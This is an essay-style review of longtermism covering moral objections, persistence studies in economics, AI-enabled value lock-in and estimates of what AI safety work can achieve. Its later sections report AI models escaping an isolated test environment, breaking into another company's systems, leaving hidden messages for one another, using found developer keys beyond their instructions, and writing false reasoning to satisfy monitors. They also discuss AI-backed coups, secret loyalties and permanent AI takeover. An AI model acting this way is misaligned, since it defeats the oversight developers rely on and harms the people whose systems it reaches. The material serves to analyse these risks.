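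The strength of a claim also depends on who is acting. If a treaty between governments cut the risk of extinction this year by one percentage point, everyone alive would gain nearly five months of life on average. That is more than the child gains from the net, and it doesn't depend on the claims of future people. Curran's objection therefore applies more strongly to a philanthropist who reduces the risk slightly than to governments that could reduce it a lot.

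### Present harm and present neglect

The philosopher Peter Singer, whose writing on poverty helped inspire effective altruism, is sympathetic to much of the longtermist case. But in *The Hinge of History* (2021) he warned that viewing current problems through the risk of extinction can make them look negligible and can seem to justify almost anything that improves the odds of survival. He recalled that Lenin and Stalin justified their crimes with Marx's vision of communism as the goal of history, and that Hitler justified his with the promise of a thousand-year Reich.

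The arithmetic alone does not rule out using huge expected values to justify mass killing. Bostrom valued reducing the probability of existential catastrophe by one in a hundred million at a hundred million lives. A leader who thought a war would reduce the risk by that much could accept ten million deaths and still count the benefit as ten times the loss. Nobody could check whether the war would have so small an effect on the risk. Greaves and MacAskill's version forbids such a war because it would break a serious moral rule, but a government could easily use the numbers without the rule.

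Other critics, including the philosopher Émile Torres, charge that longtermism distracts from people who are suffering now. Singer advised reducing the risk of extinction in ways that also help people alive today, such as through education and poverty relief. Greaves and Tarsney give health systems as a similar example. More than half of the world's countries have systems below the minimum international standard, and raising them to it would help ordinary patients and make a dangerous outbreak easier to detect. Greaves and Tarsney also say that causes with such obvious present benefits often have plenty of money already, so a further donation may achieve less.

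Their main reply to the charge is that the standard argument requires little. Under minimal longtermism, a transport minister can plan buses without considering the next million years. To estimate how much the world might have to spend on the far future, they assume that it now spends 0.001% of its output on existential risk, and that each doubling of spending, whether on safety or on consumption, brings the same gain as the last. If an extra dollar spent on safety now does ten times as much good as a dollar given to someone in extreme poverty, the best share to spend on safety is about 0.25% of world output. If it does 10,000 times as much good, the best share is 71%, which leaves each person about $3,600 a year to live on.

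On Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate, a dollar spent on AI safety does 4,000 times as much good as a dollar spent on bednets. Even if bednets were no better than giving cash to the poor, the same calculation would imply spending half of world output on AI safety. A longtermist who asks for only modest spending therefore has to think either that the true ratio is much lower or that useful projects run out much faster than the calculation assumes.

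Greaves and Tarsney doubt that a society could run this way. They picture most workers employed in asteroid defence, AI safety and counterterrorism, living on rice and beans with hardly any health care, and expect people would burn out or rebel. They also distinguish what would be best from what people are obliged to do. Most people who deny that they have to give 99% of their income to the poor still think they should give something, and they could take the same attitude to the far future.

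## How long the effects of past decisions have lasted

Nobody can owe the far future much if nothing done today will affect it. In Tarsney's models, the value of a grant depended heavily on how soon later events would cancel its effects, and he had no measured rate to use. History offers some evidence on whether human choices have lasting effects and whether anyone could have predicted them. These are separate questions, because a decision can easily have effects for centuries that nobody foresaw.

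Economists have studied lasting effects mainly by comparing places that a past event affected with similar places that it did not affect. They call this subject persistence.

### Mines, slave raids and ploughs

In 1573 the Spanish government began requiring each of more than 200 indigenous communities in Peru and Bolivia to send a seventh of its adult men to work in silver and mercury mines. This system, the mita, lasted until 1812. Communities outside its boundary sent no one. Dell (2010), in *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita*, compared areas along a stretch of the boundary where altitude, ethnicity and earlier tax rates were much the same on both sides.

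Among 1,478 households within 100 kilometres of the boundary, those in former mita districts consumed about 25% less in 2001 than those outside. Among nearly 159,000 schoolchildren, stunted growth was about 6 percentage points more common inside the boundary. When Dell controls most flexibly for latitude and longitude, the consumption gap is about as large but no longer statistically significant.

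Dell traces the gap partly to landownership. Colonial officials restricted large estates in mita districts because the estates would have competed with the mines for workers. Estates developed outside the boundary instead, and their owners later used political connections to obtain roads that small farmers still use. This contradicts the well-known theory that large estates slowed Latin America's growth. An official in 1573 could hardly have foreseen that restricting estates would leave a district with worse roads four centuries later.

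Nunn and Wantchekon (2011), in *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa*, asked whether slave raiding had made people less trusting. Enslavement often involved betrayal, and almost 20% of the 144 former slaves whom a missionary interviewed in the 1840s had been sold by relatives or friends. Nunn and Wantchekon matched records of slave shipments with a 2005 survey of about 20,000 people from 185 ethnic groups in 17 countries. People whose ancestors had suffered more raids trusted their relatives, neighbours and local councils less.

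The slave trade's effect on trust is modest. An increase of one standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) in a group's exposure to the slave trade goes with a fall of 0.10 to 0.16 standard deviations in trust. By these estimates, the slave trade explains roughly 1% of the variation in how much people trust their neighbours. The exposure of people's ancestors mattered at least twice as much as the history of the place where they now live, which suggests that families passed the mistrust on.

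Nunn and Wantchekon allow that the slave trade's effect may be temporary. They cite a study which found that, after 45 years of separation, East Germans favoured government intervention more than West Germans did. The study estimated that this difference would disappear within 20 to 40 years. The slave trade lasted for over 400 years and had ended only about a century before the survey, so its effects could still be fading.

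A third study goes back much further. In *Persistence*, a survey of this research, Voth (2020) explains that Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn found that fewer women have jobs today in societies whose ancestors used the plough, even though few people there still farm. They argued that ploughing needed upper-body strength and so gave men more power in the household. Voth thinks their case would be stronger if they had shown that these societies already had more unequal gender roles in the past. If the difference appeared only after 1950, the plough would be an unlikely cause.

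### When neighbouring places look alike

Northern Italy is richer than southern Italy, so almost anything else that varies from north to south will seem related to income. Neighbouring places also resemble each other, so a hundred villages may provide little more information than a handful, but ordinary statistical tests treat them as a hundred separate pieces of evidence.

Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, show that tests linking the past to the present can mislead when they ignore similarities between neighbouring places. They scattered 250 imaginary towns across a map and gave each town two random values, one "historical" and one "modern". The two values were unrelated, but each was similar in neighbouring towns. A test that ignored this similarity found a statistically significant link in 38% of simulations, when the correct rate is about 5%.

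They then retested 30 published studies, using one leading result from each. The table gives p-values for six of them. A p-value is the probability of finding a link at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| Past condition and later outcome | Original test | Allowing for simple regional trends | Full correction |
|---|---|---|---|
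| Mita and household consumption, Peru | 0.001 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Slave trade and trust, Africa | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0.58 |
| Plough use and women's employment | below 0.001 | 0.045 | 0.18 |
| Technology in 1000 BC and income today | 0.002 | 0.83 | 0.23 |
| Medieval pogroms and Nazi votes, Germany | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.07 |
| Inquisition and income today, Spain | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0.03 |

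The full correction removes broad geographical patterns and then treats the data as a few large regions, usually four. Only two of the 30 studies still had p-values below 0.05 after this correction, the study of the Inquisition and one that linked folklore to trust.

The test is hard to pass with so few regions. An estimated effect normally has to be about twice its standard error (the usual measure of its uncertainty) to count as significant, but with four regions it has to be 3.2 times its standard error, so a real effect could easily fail. Conley and Kelly stress that they have not disproved any of the studies. They write that history's legacy may be overwhelming or trivial, and "we just cannot tell with the data at hand."

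Voth had answered an earlier version of this criticism, which Kelly published in 2019. He objected that Kelly had tested the first and simplest calculation in each paper and ignored the controls that the researchers added later. One of the papers links Protestantism to literacy in nineteenth-century Prussia. Random noise produced a stronger result 56% of the time in that paper's simplest calculation, but 1% of the time with all the controls.

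That reply does not apply to the 2024 paper, which tested calculations with full controls and still found a p-value of 0.12 for the Prussian study. Voth's stronger objection is that Kelly judged papers with several outcomes by only one of them. For example, Conley and Kelly retested Dell's result for consumption but not the one for stunted growth, which is based on about a hundred times as many observations.

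Some findings have been retested with new or recoded data. Zanella's replication study reproduced Nunn and Wantchekon's findings from the 2005 survey, but some of the central ones did not hold in later rounds. The study of German pogroms has held up better so far. A critic used language models to recode its medieval sources, changing about 8% of the entries. Voigtländer and Voth (2026) report in *Persistence Perpetuated, Response to Joseph Francis* that towns that attacked their Jewish communities in 1348–49 still appear more anti-Semitic in the 1920s and 1930s.

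The two sides have moved closer on method. Voth is now a co-author of *Testing and Correcting for Spatial Unit Roots in Regression Analysis* (Becker, Boll and Voth, 2026), which provides software for detecting false results of this kind. He also concedes that journals rarely publish studies that find no effect. For example, there are good reasons to expect less equal attitudes to women in places that once persecuted witches, but he knows of no paper that reports such a link. He suspects it can't be proven. If so, lasting effects look more common in the published studies than they are.

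### Institutions that survived

Some institutions have lasted far longer than the states that created them. China's imperial examinations for officials first appeared under the Han dynasty, which ruled for about four centuries. According to Voth, the core of the system lasted more than two thousand years. Christianity is about two thousand years old, and Buddhism is older. Roman law, compiled under the emperor Justinian in the sixth century, still influences legal codes across much of Europe and Latin America.

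Constitutions and states have often been much less durable. The oldest written national constitution still in force, that of the United States, dates only from 1789. France has adopted more than ten since 1791, and the Soviet Union lasted 69 years.

Surviving religions such as Buddhism are a biased sample, because few people can name the sects that died out. Suppose a thousand institutions each had a 1% chance of ending every year. About seven would still exist after 500 years, and people might credit their founders with unusual wisdom, even though each survivor would be as likely to end in the following year as it had been at the start. Age is evidence of durability only if some institutions are more durable than others, and testing that requires counting the ones that failed.

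A surviving institution may also abandon what its founders or earlier members believed. Most Christian churches accepted slavery for centuries and now condemn it. Someone who founded a church to preserve a particular moral view could therefore have created a lasting institution that later rejected that view.

Old choices can also persist because changing them is expensive. Voth describes a study of towns after the fall of the Roman Empire. Most towns in Britain collapsed, so new towns could later grow in places with better access to rivers and the sea. Towns in France survived and stayed where the Romans had built them, even when other sites would have been better for trade.

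An effect can disappear and return. Ottoman armies devastated parts of Austria during campaigns against Vienna in 1529 and 1683. During the twentieth century, the towns they had attacked were no more right-wing than others. Then in 2005 the far-right Freedom Party began campaigning against Turkish membership of the European Union, and its support grew most in those towns. A study in 2010 might have concluded that the effect had lasted all along, even though one in 1990 would have concluded that it had disappeared.

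### Do populations recover from disasters?

Parfit's comparison of two nuclear wars assumed that survivors would rebuild. Alexandrie and Eden (2025), who describe their chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* in a forum *Summary thread*, question whether population would recover even from a much smaller disaster. If a catastrophe killed 10% of people and every later generation was also 10% smaller, it would cost as many future lives for each person killed as extinction would. If the population recovered fully, it would cost hardly any. The special priority of preventing extinction therefore depends on at least partial recovery. (The forum summary states the effect of recovery on this ratio the wrong way round.)

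Alexandrie and Eden examined three models of how birth rates respond to a disaster. After a pandemic that kills people but leaves buildings and machines intact, recovery is guaranteed only in the Malthusian model, in which population grows until limited resources stop it. None of the models guarantees recovery from a disaster that destroys people, equipment and natural resources in equal proportion. Europe's population eventually recovered from the Black Death, but its farming societies fit the Malthusian model much better than modern societies do.

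### How far ahead can people predict?

Even if some effects last, people who want to improve the distant future have to know which actions will have good lasting effects. The record of long-term forecasting is little help. The funder Open Philanthropy examined past forecasts of ten or more years ahead in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* and found it difficult to learn much from them, partly because many were too vague to score. For political and economic forecasts in general, Tarsney cites research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which experts sometimes did little better than chance.

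David Rhys Bernard and Eva Vivalt wrote a chapter on long-range forecasting in *Essays on Longtermism*. *Bridging Data and Humanity*, a forum essay responding to the chapter, reports that they see non-linear change and incomplete data as major obstacles. Forecasters also get very little practice at long-range forecasting. Over a forty-year career, someone could make and check forty one-year forecasts in succession but only two twenty-year ones, and no one lives long enough to learn from a series of century-long forecasts.

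Historical economic data give a rough idea of how predictions become less accurate over longer periods. Voth reports that differences in income between countries in 1500 explain 20% of the differences in 1998, and that the share is higher for later starting dates, up to 64%. A forecaster in 1500 who expected rich countries to stay rich would have done better than chance, but would have missed China's decline, the fall of the Caribbean sugar islands and the rise of South Korea. Predicting the effect of a particular decision is even harder, because it requires knowing what would have happened without it.

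### From thousands of years to millions

None of these studies measures how quickly an effect fades over thousands of years. Dell's results for living standards come from 2001 and 2005, about 190 years after the mita ended. If half of the original effect had disappeared by then and it kept halving at the same rate, less than 3% would remain after a thousand years and less than a quadrillionth after ten thousand. But the same results would fit an effect that was not fading, or one still growing.

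If people settle other stars, the case for Tarsney's pandemic grant requires the rate of cancelling events to be below about 1.3% per century. Being 95% confident that the rate is that low would take about 22,000 years of observation without a cancelling event, and written history covers only about 5,000. Researchers could reach 22,000 by adding up the years observed across several effects, but only if they had chosen the effects before knowing which had lasted.

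The historical record is more relevant to attempts to establish good values or institutions than to attempts to prevent extinction, because extinction is permanent. A founder who wants such values to last for a million years needs a way to preserve them that earlier founders lacked, and some people expect AI to provide one.

Better evidence could change how likely people think lasting influence is. If researchers measured the same effect at several dates, they could see whether it was fading. If, before looking at the results, they announced which past events they would study, they would also count events that left no trace. Forecasters could write down precise predictions for 2050 and 2075 for others to score later.

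Academic economists may not do much of this work. In the same *Summary thread*, a contributor to another chapter argues that leading economics journals favour precise estimates of cause and effect from large data sets, and leave little room for expert forecasts or narrative history. Yet some of the most useful evidence might be a simple list of the charitable funds, schools and religious orders founded in, say, 1790, showing what each was for and what became of it. The list would include Benjamin Franklin's two funds and all the ones that failed.

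## Whether advanced AI could make an early choice permanent

Past founders of schools, churches and states all died, and their successors often wanted something different. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work that people can do, might remove both obstacles to making a choice permanent. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that AGI would make it technically possible to set up an institution that pursues almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They focus mainly on feasibility and say little about whether anyone would want to build such an institution. MacAskill builds on their argument in Forethought's essay on path dependence.

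### Storing a goal exactly

A written constitution leaves later judges to guess what its drafters would have thought about cases they never imagined. Finnveden and colleagues suggest instead preserving a whole mind that later officials could ask for a ruling, such as a simulation of a human brain or an AI built to understand the founders' aims. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could ask the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the US Constitution means.

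Computer files can become corrupted, but keeping spare copies makes lasting errors very unlikely. Suppose each bit (a single 0 or 1) has a 1.5 in 100 billion chance of flipping on any given day. Over a billion years, a bit would have only a 0.4% chance of never flipping. If the computer instead stores five copies of each bit and resets them all to the majority value once a day, an error persists only if at least three copies flip on the same day. A petabyte of data (a million gigabytes) would then have a 99.99% chance of lasting a billion years without an error.

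Keeping the whole file in five places would protect it against fires and earthquakes. If each site had a 0.1% chance of destruction on any day, and engineers replaced it within a day, there would be a 99.96% chance that at every point in the billion years at least one copy was intact. In total, one petabyte of data would need 25 petabytes of storage, which is cheap if only a few crucial minds need this protection.

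The calculation assumes that failures are independent. That is reasonable for cosmic rays but not for a war or a government order to delete every copy. The calculation also assumes a working civilisation that can supply electricity and replace old machines.

### Making the staff loyal

An institution also needs staff to carry out its goal, and human staff have ambitions and doubts of their own. AGI could do all their jobs if someone had solved alignment, the problem of making an AI reliably pursue the goals its designers intend. Finnveden and colleagues think that enough time and effort would probably solve it, though they don't predict that a solution will come in time. An aligned AI could be more dependable than people, because designers could test it in many simulated emergencies and perhaps read its thoughts directly.

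Even an aligned system might change as it learns. People seem to store their values as a mixture of habits and intuitions, and if AGI does the same, new experiences could gradually shift its values. The proposed remedy is to start up a fresh copy of the original system whenever an important or unfamiliar question comes up. The copy has no information about events since the original was created, so someone has to brief it, and a slanted briefing could bias its ruling. To reduce this risk, the institution could brief several copies in different ways and have them debate the question.

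AIs that do routine work could be reset to a tested state at regular intervals. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a regime that keeps a snapshot of a perfectly loyal model and continually replaces its AI workforce with new copies of that model.

### Keeping rivals out

The last step assumes that most of the world's economic and military power backs the institution at the start. The institution could then build loyal AI systems that far outnumbered everyone else. It would have to watch other people closely enough to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction, setting up a rival power or leaving for unoccupied parts of space.

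Natural disasters would threaten an AI-run institution less than they threaten people. A large asteroid impact or volcanic eruption endangers civilisation mainly by filling the air with dust that blocks the sun for a few years, and machines could run on other sources of energy. Finnveden and colleagues recognise two main limits on how long such an institution could last: a meeting with a powerful alien civilisation and the eventual exhaustion of usable resources.

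### Undying rulers and designed successors

MacAskill describes several other ways values could last, some of which need no constitution. If Stalin had been able to copy his mind into a computer in the 1950s, he could have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Medicine that stopped ageing would also let rulers stay in power.

Even mortal rulers could choose successors designed to agree with them. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems whose preferences somebody has selected, and parents might eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator whose subjects were built to approve of the regime would not need to spy on them. Moral views could also become fixed in a democracy. If moral progress depends on each generation having somewhat different views from the last, parents who passed on their own morality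 exactly would end it.

People might also edit their own minds. A believer could make their faith immune to future evidence, and a party member could prove their loyalty by making it irreversible. Social pressure might push ordinary people to do the same with whatever opinions were respectable at the time.

Other changes would remove the things that usually upset an established order. New inventions have often done this, but a civilisation that had discovered nearly everything it could would have few left to make. Better forecasting would help leaders avoid mistakes. If one group held all the power, no foreign competitor could force it to change. And if defence became much easier than attack, even rival powers could keep what they had, including any star systems they had settled first. Finnveden and colleagues think some combination of these changes might stabilise the world's values without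 much effort from anyone.

### From ten years to a million

A government could make its rule permanent even if it lacked the technology to do so when it took power. MacAskill imagines a world government that can be fairly sure of staying in office for ten years. It uses that time to secure another twenty years, and then another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity" and thinks it may already be possible, because AGI could arrive before a government's first period of security ran out. Even the American founders might turn out to have reached it, if the United States develops superintelligence first and AI institutions then enforce the liberal values in its constitution.

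Seventeen steps of this kind would cover 1.3 million years, but the regime has to survive every one. If each step has a 90% chance of success, the chance of completing all seventeen is 17%. At 99% it is 84%. As with extinction risk, the regime can last forever only if the chance of failure falls quickly enough from one step to the next. So as the periods double in length, rulers would also have to become steadily better at predicting and preventing whatever might bring them down. MacAskill argues that superintelligent advisers would help them do this.

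### How much this century might settle

MacAskill estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in the future's value, and that most of this will come from something other than human extinction or AI taking power from people. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread around their average. Suppose the future is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100. There are at least two ways for a century to remove a third of the variance, on average:

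- It has a one in three chance of settling the outcome completely, and otherwise settles nothing.
- It always shifts the odds, so that the chance of the good outcome moves from 50% to either 79% or 21%.

The estimate is therefore compatible with a modest chance of total lock-in or with a near-certainty of something much weaker.

Forethought's essay gives reasons for the estimate but doesn't calculate it from them. MacAskill thinks AGI will very likely arrive this century and more likely than not bring explosive technological progress. A country with a small lead could then quickly become far stronger than the rest. Its leaders would want surveillance to protect people from cheap biological weapons, which would also help them stay in office. If they expected to live for thousands of years, they would have selfish as well as ideological reasons to hold on to power.

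He also points out that rulers have often tried to make their beliefs permanent. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 people, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe. Mary I of England burned Protestants and made everyone attend Catholic Mass, but Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass a few years later. These cases are good evidence that some people will attempt lock-in if they can, but Mary's failure makes them poor evidence that it will work.

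A forum critique, *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, finds MacAskill's case for lasting effects surprisingly strong but says he gives no evidence that anyone can predict whether those effects will be good. That is a little too harsh, because MacAskill does argue that people who become dictators are more likely than others to be sadistic or psychopathic, which is a reason to expect a permanent dictatorship to go worse than average. But few choices are that clear, and it would be much harder to say which of two democratic constitutions would produce the better civilisation after a million years.

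A commenter in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* goes further and argues that editing ourselves and designing our descendants would make future people so different from us that we should expect their future to be neither good nor bad on average. But people could also use these technologies to keep their descendants much like themselves.

### An end to the time of perils?

Thorstad found little reason to expect existential risk to fall to a very low level soon. But he did not examine the possibility that AI might put civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage the danger, because he thought this raised too many difficult questions about AI to settle in one paper.

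The institution that Finnveden and colleagues describe would be such an entity. To protect itself, it would have to stop anyone from building weapons that could destroy it, store what it needed in many places, and prepare for natural disasters. If its goals included keeping people alive, these precautions would also protect them.

This could restore the astronomical stakes that Thorstad's argument removes. In his Simple Model, cutting this century's 20% risk by a tenth was worth only a tenth of a century. If an AI-backed order lowers the risk in later centuries to one in a million, the same cut is worth about 20,000 centuries. But this depends on the order lasting: if it has a 1% chance of collapsing each century, and the risk then returns to 20%, the cut is worth only about two centuries.

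Anyone who relies on AI in this way to answer Thorstad must therefore accept much of the case for lock-in. The lock-in might cover only a ban on certain weapons, one of the examples Finnveden and colleagues give, and leave every other question open. But a force that could detect and stop every secret weapons laboratory for a million years could also enforce almost anything else, and people would have to trust whoever controlled it not to do so.

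In his 2022 book, *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill described something similar as the "lock-in paradox", in which people may have to make a few institutions permanent to prevent a worse and more complete lock-in. Robin Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, replied that a central power strong enough to limit competition between countries, so that people could reflect calmly on their values, would probably freeze those values much sooner than competition would.

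### Rivals

Hanson also denied that immortality leads to stable values or a takeover. Nations and firms can outlive their members, but their aims change. Software doesn't age, but it stops working properly as everything around it changes. Until recently, biologists thought individual bacteria were immortal, yet bacteria have always competed with one another. He thought only a sudden leap by a single AI could produce the kind of takeover MacAskill described, and he considered this unlikely.

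His examples are good evidence against the view that long life is enough to make a choice permanent. They are weaker evidence against the proposal to check later systems against an original, because no nation or firm has been able to consult an unchanged copy of its founder. His doubt about the takeover is harder to answer, because the 2022 argument starts from the assumption that an institution already dominates the world.

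If several powers survive, competition might determine which values last. In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) considers how this could happen even if alignment were solved. He imagines "locust-like" agents that want only to grow and consume. Anyone who wants a galaxy for some other purpose has to save part of it, but the locusts would burn all of it to reach the next one 1% faster. Nobody could bargain with them to slow down, because they want nothing else. The future might then settle into a lasting pattern that no one had chosen, and the values people started with would make little difference.

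Preventing this would mean limiting competition, and Carlsmith isn't sure that is possible. Selection operates between companies, countries and ideas, and inside any organisation that tries to control them. Trying to limit it could end in tyranny or stagnation. He still thinks the best futures would need some limits, at least on agents like the locusts.

One reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill's short summary of his essay, asked what would happen if several undying rulers with different values fought one another. The reader expected something like natural selection, with no fixed result. Finnveden and colleagues accept that rivalry could prevent lock-in, but add that rivals might instead agree to set up a joint institution, or might each become so secure that relations between them stopped changing. Nobody has good evidence about which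 outcome is most likely. In the *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, from December 2025, Millidge says that people roughly understand the problem of a single dominant AI but have almost no idea how a world with many AIs would develop.

### Unforeseen cases and changes of mind

An institution can preserve its goal perfectly and still produce an outcome its founders never intended. For example, an AI required to create as much happiness as possible might find a seemingly convincing argument that a new kind of digital mind would be twice as happy for the same amount of energy. If the argument contains a subtle mistake, the institution might fill the galaxy with minds that feel nothing. Checking with the original AI wouldn't help if it was prone to the same mistake.

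How an AI interprets its instructions can also change. An AI told to protect all persons might learn something that changes its view of what counts as a person, and it would then follow the same rule very differently.

A very cautious institution could forbid its AIs to think about philosophical questions. Finnveden and colleagues mention this as an extreme option but don't recommend it. The ban would be hard to enforce without also halting technological progress, because new inventions keep raising such questions, for example whether a new kind of machine is conscious. It might also waste most of the future's potential value. If lock-in is feasible only with these sacrifices, its feasibility matters less to a founder.

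*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that people can never specify everything they value, so any fixed objective will leave out things they later come to see as important. This makes lock-in more worrying, though no less likely. For example, an AI system built in 2026 might give too little weight to the interests of digital minds and be too entrenched to change by the time people noticed in 2050.

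Rulers might change their minds. MacAskill concedes that a world dictator could later give up power or think hard about what is right. He still expects the dictatorship to have lasting effects, because a dictator may well want to stay in power and would never have to listen to anyone who disagrees. He also thinks most people with power would see a reason to keep it, since giving it up risks leaving the world to their ideological opponents, whether those are fascists or liberal democrats. But Finnveden and colleagues allow that hardly anyone may want an institution they could not alter themselves. If so, the most durable kind of lock-in might be possible but never happen, and the longest-lived rulers would keep revising their goals.

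### What imperfect alignment would mean

Developers still can't guarantee that a model will pursue the goals they intended, so nobody could build the million-year institution today. But Finnveden and colleagues expect that if companies keep building more capable and more numerous AI systems without solving this problem, misaligned AI could eventually take control from people permanently, an outcome no human would have chosen.

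Alignment could also be good enough for a short period of rule but not for a long one. An AI security force with a one in a thousand chance of turning against its ruler each year would have a 99% chance of staying loyal for ten years but only a 37% chance of staying loyal for a thousand. A ruler hoping to entrench power step by step needs it to stay loyal only for the first ten years, and can use that time to fund better alignment research.

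The idea that someone could use AI to seize power is still mostly theoretical. *Here Are The Pathways*, a LessWrong post on routes to lock-in, describes AI-enabled coups as a convincing but new danger with little empirical research on it. People planning a coup might use AI systems with secret loyalties, meaning hidden instructions to favour a particular person or group. One proposed defence is to audit models for these loyalties.

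There is some evidence that beliefs could also become locked in more slowly, without a ruler to impose them. Language models learn from what people write, people pick up ideas from the models, and later models learn from those people. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that this loop will eventually make a population settle on false beliefs, and reports sudden, sustained drops in diversity after the release of new GPT models. The drops fit the hypothesis, but they could also have occurred because the releases changed who used the models and what they used them for. A few years of data also can't show whether opinions would diversify again once people had other models to consult.

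## How much today's AI safety decisions can change

Advanced AI might make someone's choices permanent, but the people working on AI safety today may still have little influence over how that turns out. Their influence depends on four factors:

1. the chance that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, comes soon enough for present work to affect it;
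2. the chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe;
3. the share of that risk which present effort can remove;
4. how long the difference lasts.

Multiplying the first three gives the reduction in existential risk. With illustrative values of 50%, 10% and 1%, the reduction is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0005, or 0.05 percentage points. This is a 1 in 2,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened.

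The fourth factor determines how many lives that chance saves in expectation. Counting only the eight billion people now alive, all of whom the catastrophe would kill, the figure is four million. If we also count future people, it is 25 million if humanity goes on to face a 20% risk of extinction in every century, as in Thorstad's Simple Model, and 50 billion if there are 10<sup>14</sup> future lives, as in Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate.

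The table changes one of the first three factors at a time and leaves the other two as they were:

| Factor | Low value | Risk reduction (points) | High value | Risk reduction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI comes soon | 10% | 0.01 | 90% | 0.09 |
| It causes a catastrophe | 1% | 0.005 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Share of the risk removed | 0.01% | 0.0005 | 10% | 0.5 |

The share of the risk that present effort can remove could plausibly vary by a factor of a thousand, and it has the least evidence of any factor in the estimate. People argue a great deal about when AI will arrive, but raising the probability that it arrives by a given date from 50% to 100% would only double the estimated value of present safety work.

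That share is an average over successes and failures. Suppose safety work has a 60% chance of removing 3% of the risk and a 40% chance of adding 2%, perhaps by making a dangerous system look safe enough to sell. On average, the work removes 1% of the risk. If the two chances were swapped, the average reduction would be zero.

The factors also affect one another. If AI arrives in three years instead of fifteen, developers have less time to make it safe, so catastrophe is probably more likely and people can probably remove a smaller share of the risk.

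### How soon and how dangerous

In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. In a similar survey a year earlier, that date was 2060. Asking about occupations instead of tasks moved the 2023 date back 69 years, to 2116, even though a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job.

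Two years later the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of more than 300 experts what AI would be like in 2030. On average they gave a 23% chance to the fastest of three scenarios, in which AI does years of research in days or weeks.

Such forecasts have sometimes greatly underestimated how fast AI would progress. In the institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and subject experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that by November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased model to prove the Riemann hypothesis. If "soon" means the next twenty years, 50% now looks cautious.

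Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a proof. Choices about what to research are harder to check. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the scientific literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with papers people published in 2026. The models took up similar tasks and methods but rarely the same concrete approaches. Expert reviewers, who did not know which ideas came from AI, rated the models' proposals furthest behind the human ones on likelihood of success. The comparison somewhat favors people, because ideas that fail seldom become papers.

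Estimates of the danger vary more than estimates of the date. In 2020 Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next century at one in ten. Among the 169 participants in the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Months of discussion barely narrowed the gap between the two groups' estimates.

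All three figures already allow for the possibility that transformative AI never arrives, so they correspond to the 5% that comes from multiplying the illustration's first two factors, not to the 10%. Replacing that 5% with the experts' 3% lowers the final result to 0.03 percentage points, and using the superforecasters' figure lowers it to about 0.004.

Grace and colleagues asked a question closer to the second factor. They asked researchers to suppose that machines able to do every task will exist, and to estimate how good or bad the long-run effects would be. The median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5%.

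None of these forecasters had seen the events of 2026. In July, during a cybersecurity test, a research model that OpenAI never planned to release escaped from its isolated environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart left messages for each other in a shared store of software components. That summer, other OpenAI agents searched US government websites and went beyond their instructions. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that some found developer keys and used them to get data from the Department of Education, though they gathered only public information.

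These incidents make it harder to believe that developers can contain a powerful model. They don't show how likely a permanent catastrophe is, because nobody knows what fraction of such escapes would do irreversible harm. Mills's sources also say that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning, or write a false version to satisfy the people monitoring them. This might matter more, because if it becomes common, developers will lose one of their main ways of noticing danger early.

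### What safety research can achieve

Some safety research has become quick and cheap. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, assigned AI agents to correct ten faults in small language models, including deception, invented facts and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes). Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one chip and posted the score for the others to build on.

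The best methods reduced every fault, even on a test the agents had never seen, and also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. But they didn't eliminate the faults. In two runs on sycophancy, the agents closed 23% and 29% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score.

Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because their winning method was the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the researchers had up to eight hours each and could not revise an idea after seeing its score. Still, an agent costs about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers were paid $150.

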